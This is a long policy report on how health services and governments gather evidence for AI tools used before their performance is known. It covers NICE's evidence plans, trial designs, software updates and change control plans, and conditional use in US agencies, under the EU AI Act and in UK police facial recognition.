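NICE acknowledges in its plan that the main weakness of counting missed cancers in this way is a biased estimate, because some will not come to light during the study. It suggests a separate accuracy study comparing clinicians' readings with and without the software, which would address the problem of joint results. But that study would measure agreement on which X-rays are abnormal enough to need a CT scan, and it could still leave unflagged patients without a confirmed outcome.

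For most of the other questions, NICE suggests comparing results before and after a hospital installs the software. This is cheap, but anything else that changes at the same time can easily distort the comparison. Woznitza and colleagues describe a Scottish evaluation in which the average time to treatment for lung cancer fell from 58 days to 51 after the software was introduced. The service had also gained a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the process, so nobody could tell how much of the improvement was due to the software.

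The full text of the plan, published in 2023, also lists practical obstacles, including a lack of research funding and of staff to collect the data. In June that year, the government had announced a £21 million fund for AI in diagnosis, and NICE hoped that evaluations in the hospitals the fund supported would provide some of the missing evidence.

### Running the software silently

A hospital can test software on its own patients without letting it affect their care. In silent running, also called shadow mode, the software analyses each new image, but nobody treating the patient sees the result. Staff later compare the results with the usual reports and any later diagnoses.

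Kelly and colleagues ran Google's breast screening program this way at 12 London sites for about two months. At its initial settings, the program would have recalled 11% of women in one screening service and 12% in the other, compared with 4% and 5% for the first human reader. After two weeks the researchers made it less sensitive, and its recall rates fell to 7% and 10%. In live use, hundreds of healthy women might have been called back before anyone corrected the setting. The study included only 73 cancers, so it revealed false alarms much better than missed cases.

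Running an AI tool silently does not by itself produce confirmed outcomes. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a chest X-ray program silently on 13,802 X-rays in seven Greater Manchester trusts. They did not check which of these patients had cancer, and assumed that 1% did. They measured sensitivity on a separate set of 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, of whom the program flagged 96%.

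That set included only cancers for which the original report had described an abnormality. This is defensible for a program meant to sort the queue, but the 96% does not measure whether the software finds cancers that people overlook. The study also reports that 99.95% of patients the software did not flag were free of cancer, but if 1% of patients have cancer, a program that flagged nobody would score 99% on this measure. Some of the researchers worked for the companies that supplied the software and the platform it ran on.

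Silent running places modest demands on a hospital. It requires a licence, a connection to the hospital's systems and some analysis, and it delays any benefit to patients. But *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that because no one sees the output, silent running cannot show whether doctors would rely on the software too much, whether it saves time, or whether it changes what they do. Practice also varies widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that there are no formal guidelines for such tests in healthcare. A supplier's statement that its product has passed one therefore means little without details of the test.

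### Introducing it at different times in different hospitals

Hospitals can get much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison provides if they start using the software at different times. Twelve hospitals might draw lots for four starting dates, three months apart. Between the first date and the last, some hospitals have the software and others do not. If new scanners or extra staff shorten waiting times everywhere, the hospitals without the software will improve too, so analysts will not credit the software with the change.

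Randomising the order in which hospitals receive a product suits software well because a national programme can rarely equip them all at once, and drawing lots costs little more than letting the keenest go first. Every hospital also gets the product eventually, which makes it easier to recruit them than for a trial in which half go without.

The drawbacks are that hospitals must keep to dates that may not suit them and that 12 hospitals are few to compare, however many X-rays each takes. The three-month steps would be long enough to measure reporting times but too short to count missed lung cancers, many of which take six months or more to appear. To count these, analysts would have to link each X-ray to later cancer records and compare patients by whether their hospital had the software on the day of the X-ray.

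### Randomised trials inside routine care

A randomised trial avoids the problem of unconfirmed negatives without scanning healthy people. If researchers randomly assign patients to have their scans read with or without AI, the two groups should contain about the same number of cancers. Researchers can then follow both groups in the same way and compare how many cancers are found later. They do not need to confirm whether every patient has cancer, or to separate the software's contribution from the reader's.

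The Swedish MASAI trial did this for breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. In the other, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled round.

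*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (roughly 82 women against 93). The trial was designed to show that AI was not more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms. This is strong evidence that the software reduced the radiologists' reading without making screening worse, and fairly good evidence that it helped them find more cancers.

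LungIMPACT randomised days instead of patients. On some days, qXR flagged X-rays it classified as abnormal so that staff could report them first. On the others, staff worked through the queue as usual. Patients did not give individual consent, but notices explained the study and how to opt out, which one of almost 87,000 patients did.

With the alerts, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. But the median wait for a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the alerts and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and patients with lung cancer started treatment no sooner. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". Time to report is one of the measures in NICE's plan, and a hospital that had audited only that measure would have recorded a clear success.

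LungIMPACT shows that the alerts did not speed up diagnosis, but it does not answer NICE's other main question, whether radiologists find more cancers with the software than without it. NICE had said that the research under way on qXR might fill all the essential gaps in the evidence, and its committee had singled out LungIMPACT as a possible source. But the trial could not compare reading with and without the software, because radiologists had its marks every day, whether or not the alerts were on. The researchers say this was necessary because they did not ask patients for consent.

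These trials cost less per patient than most because the hospitals were already taking the images and much of the data came from existing records. They still need ethical approval, research staff and many sites. They also take long enough that the supplier may want to replace the version under test before they finish. A three-year evidence period that began when the first woman joined MASAI would have ended 21 months before the trial's main result appeared.

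## What happens to the evidence when the software changes

Trials and audits take months or years, and suppliers usually change their software in that time. A version is one fixed state of a tool, including its model, settings and decision threshold. Results a hospital collects on one version support a decision about the next only if the two behave alike.

### Who changes the tool and who notices

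A tool's performance can change when its maker updates it, when the hospital changes how staff use it, or when the patients or surrounding equipment change. If the tool runs on a general-purpose model, the supplier can also replace that model.

| What changes | Example | What the hospital can see |
|---|---|---|
| The maker updates the tool | The maker retrains a chest X-ray program on more images | The update, if the supplier announces it or the log records the version |
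| The hospital changes a threshold or workflow | Staff raise the threshold to reduce false alarms | The change itself, though staff may not record the date |
| Patients or equipment change | A new X-ray machine produces sharper images | The new machine, but not its effect on the tool |
| The supplier replaces the underlying model | A program that summarises notes moves to a newer language model | Often nothing, because the product's name and screens stay the same |

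When NICE's fracture committee assessed Rayvolve, the manufacturer objected that an unfavourable study had used an outdated version of the software. The committee had a second study to consult, but a hospital auditing its own cases would not have one.

A hospital's own changes can matter just as much. In the silent test of Google's breast screening program, the researchers lowered its recall rates by changing a setting, without changing the model. Workflow can also change without anyone intending it. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* describes a February 2026 meeting where participants expected clinicians to check a tool's output less thoroughly as they got used to it. They suggested watching for shorter review times or less feedback from users, although a busy month could produce the same signs.

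Changes to the underlying model are the hardest to see. Tools that summarise patients' notes usually run on a large language model made by another company and sold to many customers. The MHRA report lists several layers that a supplier can alter in such a tool: the model, the rules that control how the tool uses it, the background information it receives, and its settings. A change in one layer can affect the others. If the model's developer withdraws it, the supplier has to switch to another, even if a hospital is halfway through an audit.

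Surgical devices change too, which is why NICE wants registers to log modifications. But a hospital usually has to order a new model of a device, which leaves a purchase record and gives surgeons something new to handle, whereas a software update may change an AI tool without leaving a purchase record or giving staff anything new to handle.

### Ten cancers per version

Suppose a hospital uses a tool on 6,000 cases over three years, and 60 of the patients have cancer. If the tool never changes and detects 48 of the 60, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 89%.

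If the maker updates the tool every six months, the hospital uses six versions, each on about 1,000 cases with 10 cancers. A version that detects 8 of its 10 also has a sensitivity of 80%, but the interval now runs from about 44% to 97%, so that version might miss anywhere from a few percent to more than half of all cancers.

Combining the results from all six versions restores the narrower interval, but the combined figure describes the current version only if all six perform alike. Suppose the first five versions each detected 9 of their 10 cancers and the sixth detected 3. The total would still be 48 of 60, so the hospital could report a sensitivity of 80% while using a version that had detected only 30% of its cancers.

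A fall that steep would stand out if anyone looked at the versions separately, but smaller ones would not. Even if all six versions have a true sensitivity of 80%, there is a 54% chance that at least one will detect six or fewer of its ten cancers. A version whose true sensitivity has fallen to 60% has a 17% chance of detecting eight or more.

Analysts would need about 1,090 cancers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 75%, according to the formula that the stroke filter researchers used. If 1% of patients have cancer, that means 109,000 cases per version, but this hospital has 1,000.

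The results would also arrive late. Many missed lung cancers are not found for six months or more, and by then the supplier would have replaced the version of the software that missed them.

### Approving changes in advance

Regulators face a similar problem because they approve a device as it is at the time of approval. According to Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023), manufacturers in the UK and EU have to report "substantial" or "significant" changes to the body that certified their device. The law firm asks how the maker of a model that trains continuously could ever be certain that a change is not significant.

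Official advice is clear only for the easy cases. The NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment* gives fixing bugs as an example of a minor change. An update is significant if, for example, the software starts to act automatically where it used to need a person's input. Most retraining falls between these two examples.

The regulators' answer is the predetermined change control plan. The maker states in advance which changes it may make, how it will test each one and what result is acceptable. Once the regulator or certifying body has approved the plan, the maker can make those changes without a full new assessment. A plan for a chest X-ray program might include an entry like this one, with invented figures:

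| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retraining on more chest X-rays of adults, with the same kind of output |
| Test | 500 X-rays with confirmed cancer and 5,000 without, none of them used in training |
| Acceptable result | Sensitivity no more than 3 percentage points lower, and false alarms no more than 1 point higher |
| If the new version fails | Hospitals keep the old one |

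The United States is ahead of the UK on this. Congress wrote change control plans into device law in December 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since issued final guidance on plans for AI devices. A manufacturer can file the plan with its first application and get the FDA's approval for future changes at the same time, according to Citeline's *Full Speed Ahead*. A change outside the plan can still need a new application.

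The MHRA supports these plans but has had no specific law to base them on. It agreed five guiding principles with the FDA and Health Canada and published them as *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*. In the workshop report, the MHRA acknowledges that its guidance is still high level and that nobody has yet put it into practice.

Draft regulations that the MHRA published on 8 May 2026 would make the plans part of the law in Great Britain. Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026) says that, under the existing rules, software changes lead to an assessment of their significance and to recertification. The rules have no formal way to separate low-risk updates from those that materially affect safety, and the law firm says manufacturers delay updates as a result. Plans would be optional, and the regulations were still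 a draft in June 2026.

Regulators and NICE want to know different things, so a plan would not settle the question for NICE. In the example of 10,000 chest X-rays, the readers sent 500 people without cancer for a CT scan. One more percentage point of false alarms would add 99 scans, a rise of about a fifth. The invented plan would allow that rise, but the extra scans could overturn a judgement that the software is good value. NICE could use the maker's test results, but it would have to set its own limits.

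Many products would also fall outside the system. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the makers of many AI devices classify their own products as Class I, the lowest risk class. No outside body certifies these products, so none could approve their plans. Some programs that only transcribe consultations or draft letters for a clinician to check do not count as medical devices.

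### What the AI Airlock found

The MHRA has been testing these ideas in the AI Airlock, a "regulatory sandbox" in which it works with developers to see how rules perform before changing them. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) says a pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025, followed by a year-long second phase with seven products chosen from 51 applications.

The February 2026 workshop covered three of these products. NHS England's Safe Summarisation uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. DeepX AI's Dermosight helps pharmacies assess skin lesions that might be cancer, and Eye2Gene analyses retinal scans to help identify inherited eye diseases. Participants tried a draft MHRA flow chart for deciding whether a change is significant. Users of the chart first check whether the product's intended purpose has changed, then consider the technical change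 and its likely effect.

The participants concluded that nobody can judge how significant a change is from its technical details alone. Moving a decimal point on a screen is a trivial programming change that could endanger a patient. They thought adding training data from the same kind of patients might not be a significant change, but extending a tool from adults to children probably would be. Reducing human checks was also more likely to count as significant.

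For tools built on language models, participants thought a plan could cover small changes to the supplier's instructions to the model. They considered a move to a different version of the underlying model riskier, and thought a plan should not usually allow it. A version change during conditional use is therefore among the changes most likely to need a fresh assessment, and it is also the one hospitals are least likely to notice.

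They also agreed that somebody has to keep track of small changes that add up. Suppose a plan lets each update lower sensitivity by up to two percentage points from the previous version. Five updates could then take a tool from 80% to 70% without breaking the plan. The remedy is to compare every new version with both the previous version and the one the original evidence covers.

The MHRA programme report adds that limits should be clinically meaningful and statistically detectable. A plan to stop if sensitivity fell by five points would set a clinically meaningful limit, but the fall would not be statistically detectable in the hospital with ten cancers per version.

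These findings are informed opinion, and the MHRA says the workshop report is not its policy. Some participants also had products that would benefit from easier updates. The NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* reports that NHS England tested the idea on its own language-model tool in a virtual environment. But a virtual environment cannot show how doctors react when the summaries they rely on start to read differently.

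### The national commission

In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which heard from more than 12,000 people and reported on 10 September 2026. According to HTN, the commission said that AI models need "ongoing upkeep and timely updating" and that the current framework does not make this easy. It wants the MHRA to provide clear ways of authorising changes in advance.

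The commission also recommends something close to conditional use. In the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it compares staged authorisations to learner drivers' L-plates. New models would start under close supervision and get fuller authorisation once there was evidence that they were safe and worked in practice. According to HTN, suitable places to start would include healthcare providers that had shown they were ready to manage AI.

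Unlike NICE's scheme, staged authorisation would be under the regulator's control. A hospital can depart from NICE's advice, but a supplier can't lawfully sell a medical device without meeting the MHRA's requirements. The commission also wants monitoring to continue throughout a device's working life, whereas NICE's evidence period ends.

The March *Summary minutes* (2026) of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare record that commissioners asked what performance data regulators could see through change control plans. The commissioners agreed that they needed to consider how to build surveillance of products in use into the plans. Without it, a maker could pass every test in its own laboratory while results in hospitals got worse.

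The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). On the same day, the MHRA invited applications for a third phase of the Airlock, which will focus on monitoring devices in use and managing them safely throughout their lives (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). The government's response sets out only initial next steps, so suppliers and hospitals are still waiting for detailed rules.

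### What NICE does when a product changes or disappears

Companies in early-use assessments are supposed to tell NICE about changes that affect the evidence, but they decide for themselves which changes are significant and have an obvious reason to call an update minor. NICE's process rules also do not specify what happens to data from earlier versions, or whether permission for one version covers the next.

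When the evidence period ends, NICE re-evaluates the product in the context of the health service at that time, which is sensible because the alternatives may have changed. But if the software has also changed, the committee may have three years of data on versions that hospitals no longer use.

A product can also become unavailable. NICE removed Red dot, a program for analysing chest X-rays, from its guidance because the program was no longer available in the UK. The guidance had restricted Red dot to research, so the removal did not end a general permission to use it. If a product in conditional use became unavailable, hospitals would have to find a replacement, and most of the evidence they had collected would be of little use unless the committee accepted that it also applied to a competing product.

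In its plan for 2026/27, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, NICE commits to working with the MHRA on regulation and evidence needs and to shaping approaches to evaluating "dynamic AI products". NICE had published 17 pieces of guidance on AI medical devices when the plan was published.

### A rule for carrying evidence forward

NICE could add a workable rule for software changes to its evidence generation plans without waiting for new law. The rule would need a record of versions, a fixed set of test cases, and a short extra study for large changes.

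Keeping the record is the easiest part. The supplier would give every update, including any change to an underlying model, a version number. The hospital would record the dates of new thresholds, new scanners and changes in who checks the output. Central systems could keep some of this record. NICE's chest X-ray page describes a government pilot of a shared platform for AI imaging tools in two NHS imaging networks, with plans for a way to help monitor the tools in use.

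The fixed test set would contain stored cases with confirmed outcomes, and each new version would have to analyse all of them before hospitals installed it. Using the same cases for both versions makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the set has 500 cancers, of which the old version detects 400 and the new version 410. The new version finds 20 that the old one missed, but misses 10 that the old one found. The 95% confidence interval for the change in detection rate runs from a fall of 0.1 percentage points to a rise of 4.1. If each version had analysed a different 500 cancers, the interval would run from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 6.9.

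A set of that size is realistic for a common cancer, since the Greater Manchester researchers tested a chest X-ray program on 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer. Few hospitals could assemble such a set alone, so a national body would have to build it. That body should keep the cases secret from suppliers, who could otherwise tune their software to those cases.

Test sets become outdated as scanners, patients and medical knowledge change. The MHRA workshop discussed this in connection with Eye2Gene, because a fixed set of cases would become less representative as the tool covered more genes. Participants expected to have to update such sets, but noted that doing so changes the standard used to judge the tool. One solution is to keep the original cases, add new ones as a separate group, and test both the original and updated versions of the tool on the new group. The supplier would have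 to keep the original version working.

Language models need a different kind of test because they can give different answers to the same question. A hospital might have the old and new versions each summarise 100 sets of notes three times, and ask clinicians to check the summaries for invented details, omissions and misplaced emphasis. Checking all 600 summaries at ten minutes each would take 100 hours. A second AI system could mark them more cheaply, but workshop participants warned that it might have the same blind spots as the model being tested.

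For larger changes, stored cases are not enough, so the company would also have to do a bridging study, which tests whether evidence on the old version still applies to the new one. The new version would run silently beside the old one on live cases. If the two disagreed on 300 of 10,000 X-rays, expert readers could check those 300 in ten hours at two minutes each, and arrange CT scans where necessary. Cancers that neither version flagged would remain unconfirmed, but both versions would have missed them, so the comparison would not change. Several hospitals would have to take part, because 10,000 X-rays would contain only about 100 cancers.

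A new display or fewer human checks would instead need a live comparison, in which some hospitals, chosen by lot, switch to the new version first while the others keep the old one.

| Change | What the company has to do | What happens to the earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix or security patch that leaves every test result the same | Record it and run the test set | It still counts |
| Retraining or a new threshold, within agreed limits | Pass the test set, compared with the original version | It still counts, with results also shown by version |
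| New group of patients, new display, fewer human checks or a new underlying model | Pass the test set and a bridging study | It counts if the bridging study succeeds |
| Any version that fails its bridging study | Keep that version in research only | It supports only the older version |

If a bridging study failed, hospitals could keep using the old version of the tool. The whole product would go back to research only if the supplier could no longer provide that version, for example because the underlying model was no longer available. Hospitals would then have to do the work without the tool. The MHRA report warns that this may be unrealistic once staffing and workflows have changed, so a hospital should plan for it before giving up the staff who used to do the work.

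New scanners and new kinds of patients need a separate check, because old stored images can't reveal their effect. The quickest check is to track the share of cases that the tool flags. If it flagged 58 in every 1,000 X-rays before a new machine arrived and flags 90 in the next 1,000, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tool may be finding more disease or raising more false alarms, and someone should find out which. This check doesn't require confirmed outcomes, but it would miss a change that added as many flags as it removed.

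### When updates come every month

The rule works reasonably well if the software is updated every six months. The supplier would run the test set five times in three years. If two of the updates were large enough to need a two-month bridging study each, those studies would take four of the 36 months.

Monthly updates are much harder to manage. The hospital in the earlier example would use 36 versions, with about 167 cases and fewer than two cancers for each, so results by version would be almost meaningless. The company would also have to run the test set 35 times. If a sound version had a 5% chance of failing each test by chance, there would be an 83% chance of at least one false alarm over the three years. Weak versions would have more chances to pass by luck, and a company that learned its score every month could gradually fit its software to the test.

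The simplest answer is for suppliers to bundle routine changes into one or two releases a year during the evidence period, with an exception for urgent safety and security fixes. A tool that learns from each new case would have to stop learning in live use, because it would otherwise change too quickly for anyone to evaluate. The supplier could still train the next version in the background.

### The cost of holding back a better version

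The main objection is that patients lose out if hospitals have to wait for an improved tool. A tool that isn't updated can also get worse as patients and equipment change, and the MHRA report notes that updates may be necessary just to maintain safety and performance. Developers at the workshop gave the example of skin cancer tools, which may work less well on darker skin because UK data include too few images of it. DeepX wanted a plan that would let it correct this as data became available. A rule that delayed the correction would prolong worse care for patients with darker skin.

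How long a delay is worth accepting depends on how often updates make a tool worse. Suppose the hospitals using a tool will see 200 patients with cancer in the six months before its next update. Suppose also that the new version has an 80% chance of detecting five more cancers in every 100 and a 20% chance of detecting ten fewer. The figures below are invented. They assume that testing always identifies a worse version and that, without testing, nobody would notice it within six months.

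| Policy | Expected extra cancers detected in six months |
|---|---|
| Install the new version at once | 4.0 |
| Install it after a two-week test, if it passes | 7.4 |
| Install it after a two-month bridging study, if it passes | 5.3 |
| Keep the old version | 0 |

Testing is worth the delay here as long as it takes less than three months. But if only one update in 20 made the tool worse, installing an update at once would lead to the detection of 8.5 extra cancers, and waiting for a two-month study would reduce that to 6.3. Any test that took longer than about 19 days would then do more harm than good. That supports running the quick test on every update and keeping bridging studies for changes more likely to make the tool worse, such as a new underlying model.

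## Conditional use of AI outside medicine

Organisations outside medicine also use AI tools before anyone knows how well they work. Employers use them to screen job applicants, and police use them to find wanted people in crowds. Several governments already allow such uses under certain conditions, but they cannot rely on everything that a health service can.

### What NICE's scheme relies on

Conditional use depends on six things that health care usually supplies.

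| What the scheme needs | How medicine supplies it |
|---|---|
| An assessor independent of seller and user | A NICE committee that neither makes the device nor works for the hospital |
| Professionals with personal duties | A named surgeon who can lose the right to practise |
| A person who can be told and can refuse | The patient |
| A countable event with a later outcome | A stroke, or a cancer that the first reading missed |
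| A trial that could settle the question | Patients with and without a stroke filter |
| Someone able to withdraw permission | NICE, or the hospital's own committee |

Without an independent assessor and someone able to withdraw permission, the people who want to use a tool decide for themselves whether to continue. They can also collect data for years and learn little if they lack a countable event and a feasible trial. Even meeting all six conditions is no guarantee, since surgeons implanted vaginal mesh under special arrangements for more than nine years.

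### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for AI in federal agencies. It issued the current rules, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as people's rights, jobs, housing or safety. A tool can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

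Before using such a tool, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with the existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the tool, train its operators and maintain suitable human oversight. It must also offer people a human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". The agency must safely stop any use that does not meet these requirements.

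These rules are firmer than special arrangements, which a hospital can depart from. They also require agencies to have procedures for reassessing a tool after a significant modification, including a change to its software. But the reviewer works for the agency that wants the tool. The agency's chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting AI, can waive a requirement by finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone wrongly refused a benefit can't use it to force the agency to comply.

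Pilots are the memorandum's closest equivalent to conditional use, and they are exempt from the minimum requirements. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it. People can opt in or out "when possible", and the agency applies the usual safeguards "where practicable". Unlike NICE, which adds conditions when evidence is limited, OMB relaxes them. Doing so is defensible for a small trial lasting a few weeks, but the memorandum sets no maximum size or length.

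Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the tools. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to a pre-deployment stage. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. Five large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published updated inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions.

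Other agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying tools as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with an AI records system, and the Department of Energy did it with two Copilot products. These decisions may be correct, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights, but each agency was judging its own tools. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses, and its inspector general later called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

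Review by an inspector general is one of the better checks in the American system because the inspector general is independent of the officials who chose the tool. However, it usually happens after the tool is in use, and the public records give outsiders little information. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally by AI Analytics, counts 445 high-impact systems among 3,611. For each required safeguard, about seven in ten of the 41 agencies had provided no information. Nobody outside an agency can tell whether a safeguard it left blank is in place.

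A complete entry may not reveal much more. Congress's audit office found in February 2026 that the Homeland Security inventory contained the required information, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the inventory gives little detail on how well immigration enforcement tools perform. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department has not met even the administration's minimal standards of openness.

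Waivers were rare in April, but Homeland Security has since made them easier to use. Its new policy lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, even for prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Human oversight is also under pressure from staff cuts. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture considers such oversight untenable because the department has lost staff.

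Hiring is a hard case for any evidence scheme. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management advised that AI tools that help evaluate job applicants are probably not high-impact. An agency that follows this advice does not have to test or monitor such a tool under the memorandum, and ordinary records would not reveal the tool's mistakes.

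Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 job applicants and an agency hires 50 of the top 100. A year later, the agency can see how well those 50 do the job, but it will never know how the other 950 would have done. A missed cancer is usually discovered eventually, but a good applicant ranked 400th never gets the chance to show that the ranking was wrong. The agency could learn something by interviewing 45 randomly chosen applicants from the bottom 900 without showing the interviewers the rankings. This would take extra work, and the interviewers might have the same biases as the tool.

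### Testing under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure. Developers can test such systems in two ways before selling them.

One is a regulatory sandbox, in which a developer works under the supervision of a public authority. According to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), processing personal data in the sandbox must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. Like silent running in a hospital, a sandbox therefore can't show what happens when officials act on the tool's advice.

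The other is testing in real-world conditions under *Article 60* of the EU AI Act. The provider writes a plan covering the test's aims, methods, people, places and period, and submits it to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the provider can treat the plan as approved unless national law requires explicit permission, according to *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, a summary by the compliance company The Art of Service. A test could therefore go ahead without anyone at an overworked authority having read the plan.

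A test can last six months, and the provider can extend it for another six. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, participants must first give free and informed consent. NICE's early-use assessments have no equivalent rule.

Consent is less reliable when the person asking for it has power over the person giving it. A job applicant may agree to an AI assessment because refusing seems risky. The choice is free only if a person will assess those who refuse, just as quickly and without holding the refusal against them. Even then, applicants who expect the tool to treat them badly may opt out, and the evaluation of the tool would then cover only people who trusted it.

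Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141* explains that the law allows law enforcement to test a tool without people's consent where asking for it would prevent the test. The test and its outcome must then have no negative effect on the people tested, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards. An arrest is a negative effect, so it is hard to see how police could use this exception to test a tool in live operations.

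Real-world testing is therefore closer to NICE's "research only" than to conditional use, because it has an approved plan, consent and a time limit, and takes place before the product goes on sale. To sell a high-risk system, the provider must meet the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. For most listed uses outside biometrics, the provider checks its own compliance. The Act requires monitoring after sale, but it has no intermediate stage in which permission depends on showing that the tool helps. A hiring tool could meet every requirement without choosing better staff than the old process.

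The time limit also rules out some evidence. An employer can find out within six months whether a tool shortens recruitment, but not whether the people it selected are still in the job two years later.

The EU AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for listed uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 at the latest. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that followed in 2026, also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in more products, such as vehicles.

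### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. It alerts nearby officers to likely matches, and they decide whether to stop the person. The Metropolitan Police tried cameras fixed to lampposts and similar structures in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people.

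Officers can often check a facial recognition alert within minutes by asking for identification. This is an advantage over many AI tools, and it makes false alerts easy to count. Yet the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which announced the government's plans and cited the Croydon results, does not give a false-alert rate. It describes the algorithm in the government-funded vans as independently tested but gives no test figures.

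The error rate can be much lower when measured per passer-by than per alert. If one passer-by in 10,000 set off a false alert, police could truthfully report an error rate of 0.01%, but there would be 47 false alerts among 470,000 people. If the 173 arrests came from 173 correct alerts, about one alert in five would have been wrong. The public needs both figures, broken down by race, sex and age.

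Police cannot calculate from arrests how many wanted people walked past the cameras unnoticed. They could estimate this by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past at known times. This would give police confirmed outcomes for people the system did not flag, which hospitals find much harder to get.

The Home Office says that overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% against the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. It reports no comparison area, so these figures don't show whether the cameras reduced crime. If there had been 10,000 crimes the year before, a 10.5% fall would mean 1,050 fewer. But if crime fell by 8% in similar places without cameras, only 250 of those could be due to the cameras. Police may also choose a site because crime there has been unusually high, in which case it would probably have fallen anyway.

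Police could design better studies by drawing lots for the order in which town centres get cameras, as hospitals can for software. To measure the effect on arrests, they could also switch the matching on and off on randomly chosen days, keep the same number of officers on duty, and compare how many wanted people they caught with it on and off. Switching by day would not measure deterrence, because offenders would not know whether the system was on.

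Yeung and Li (2025), in *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, studied police tests of live facial recognition in Europe, including the UK. The University of Birmingham's summary of that research, *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’*, reports that the trials failed to demonstrate clear benefits and often did not adequately comply with legal standards.

The conditions on police use of facial recognition come mainly from forces' own policies. In December 2025 the Home Office described the legal basis, in its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, as a "patchwork" of common law, data protection law and human rights law. Tech Policy Press' *Britain’s facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute* explains that in a 2026 case against the Metropolitan Police, the High Court considered only whether the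 force's general policy was lawful. A court can stop an unlawful policy, but it doesn't decide whether facial recognition is worth using.

On 4 November 2026 the government set out plans to let police use the technology only when it was proportionate and they believed that wanted people could be in the area. Tools would need rigorous, independent testing for bias. A new watchdog would oversee police use and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The plans would supply two of the missing elements, an outside assessor and a way to withdraw permission, but an injunction for breaking the rules would not stop a force that followed them from using cameras that did not work.

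None of this is law yet. On 17 November William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, was still waiting for the Police Reform Bill to come before Parliament. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but asked who would decide whether each technology works and is acceptable. He had also seen forces use live facial recognition in different ways, which would make their results hard to combine.

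### Staged release by AI developers

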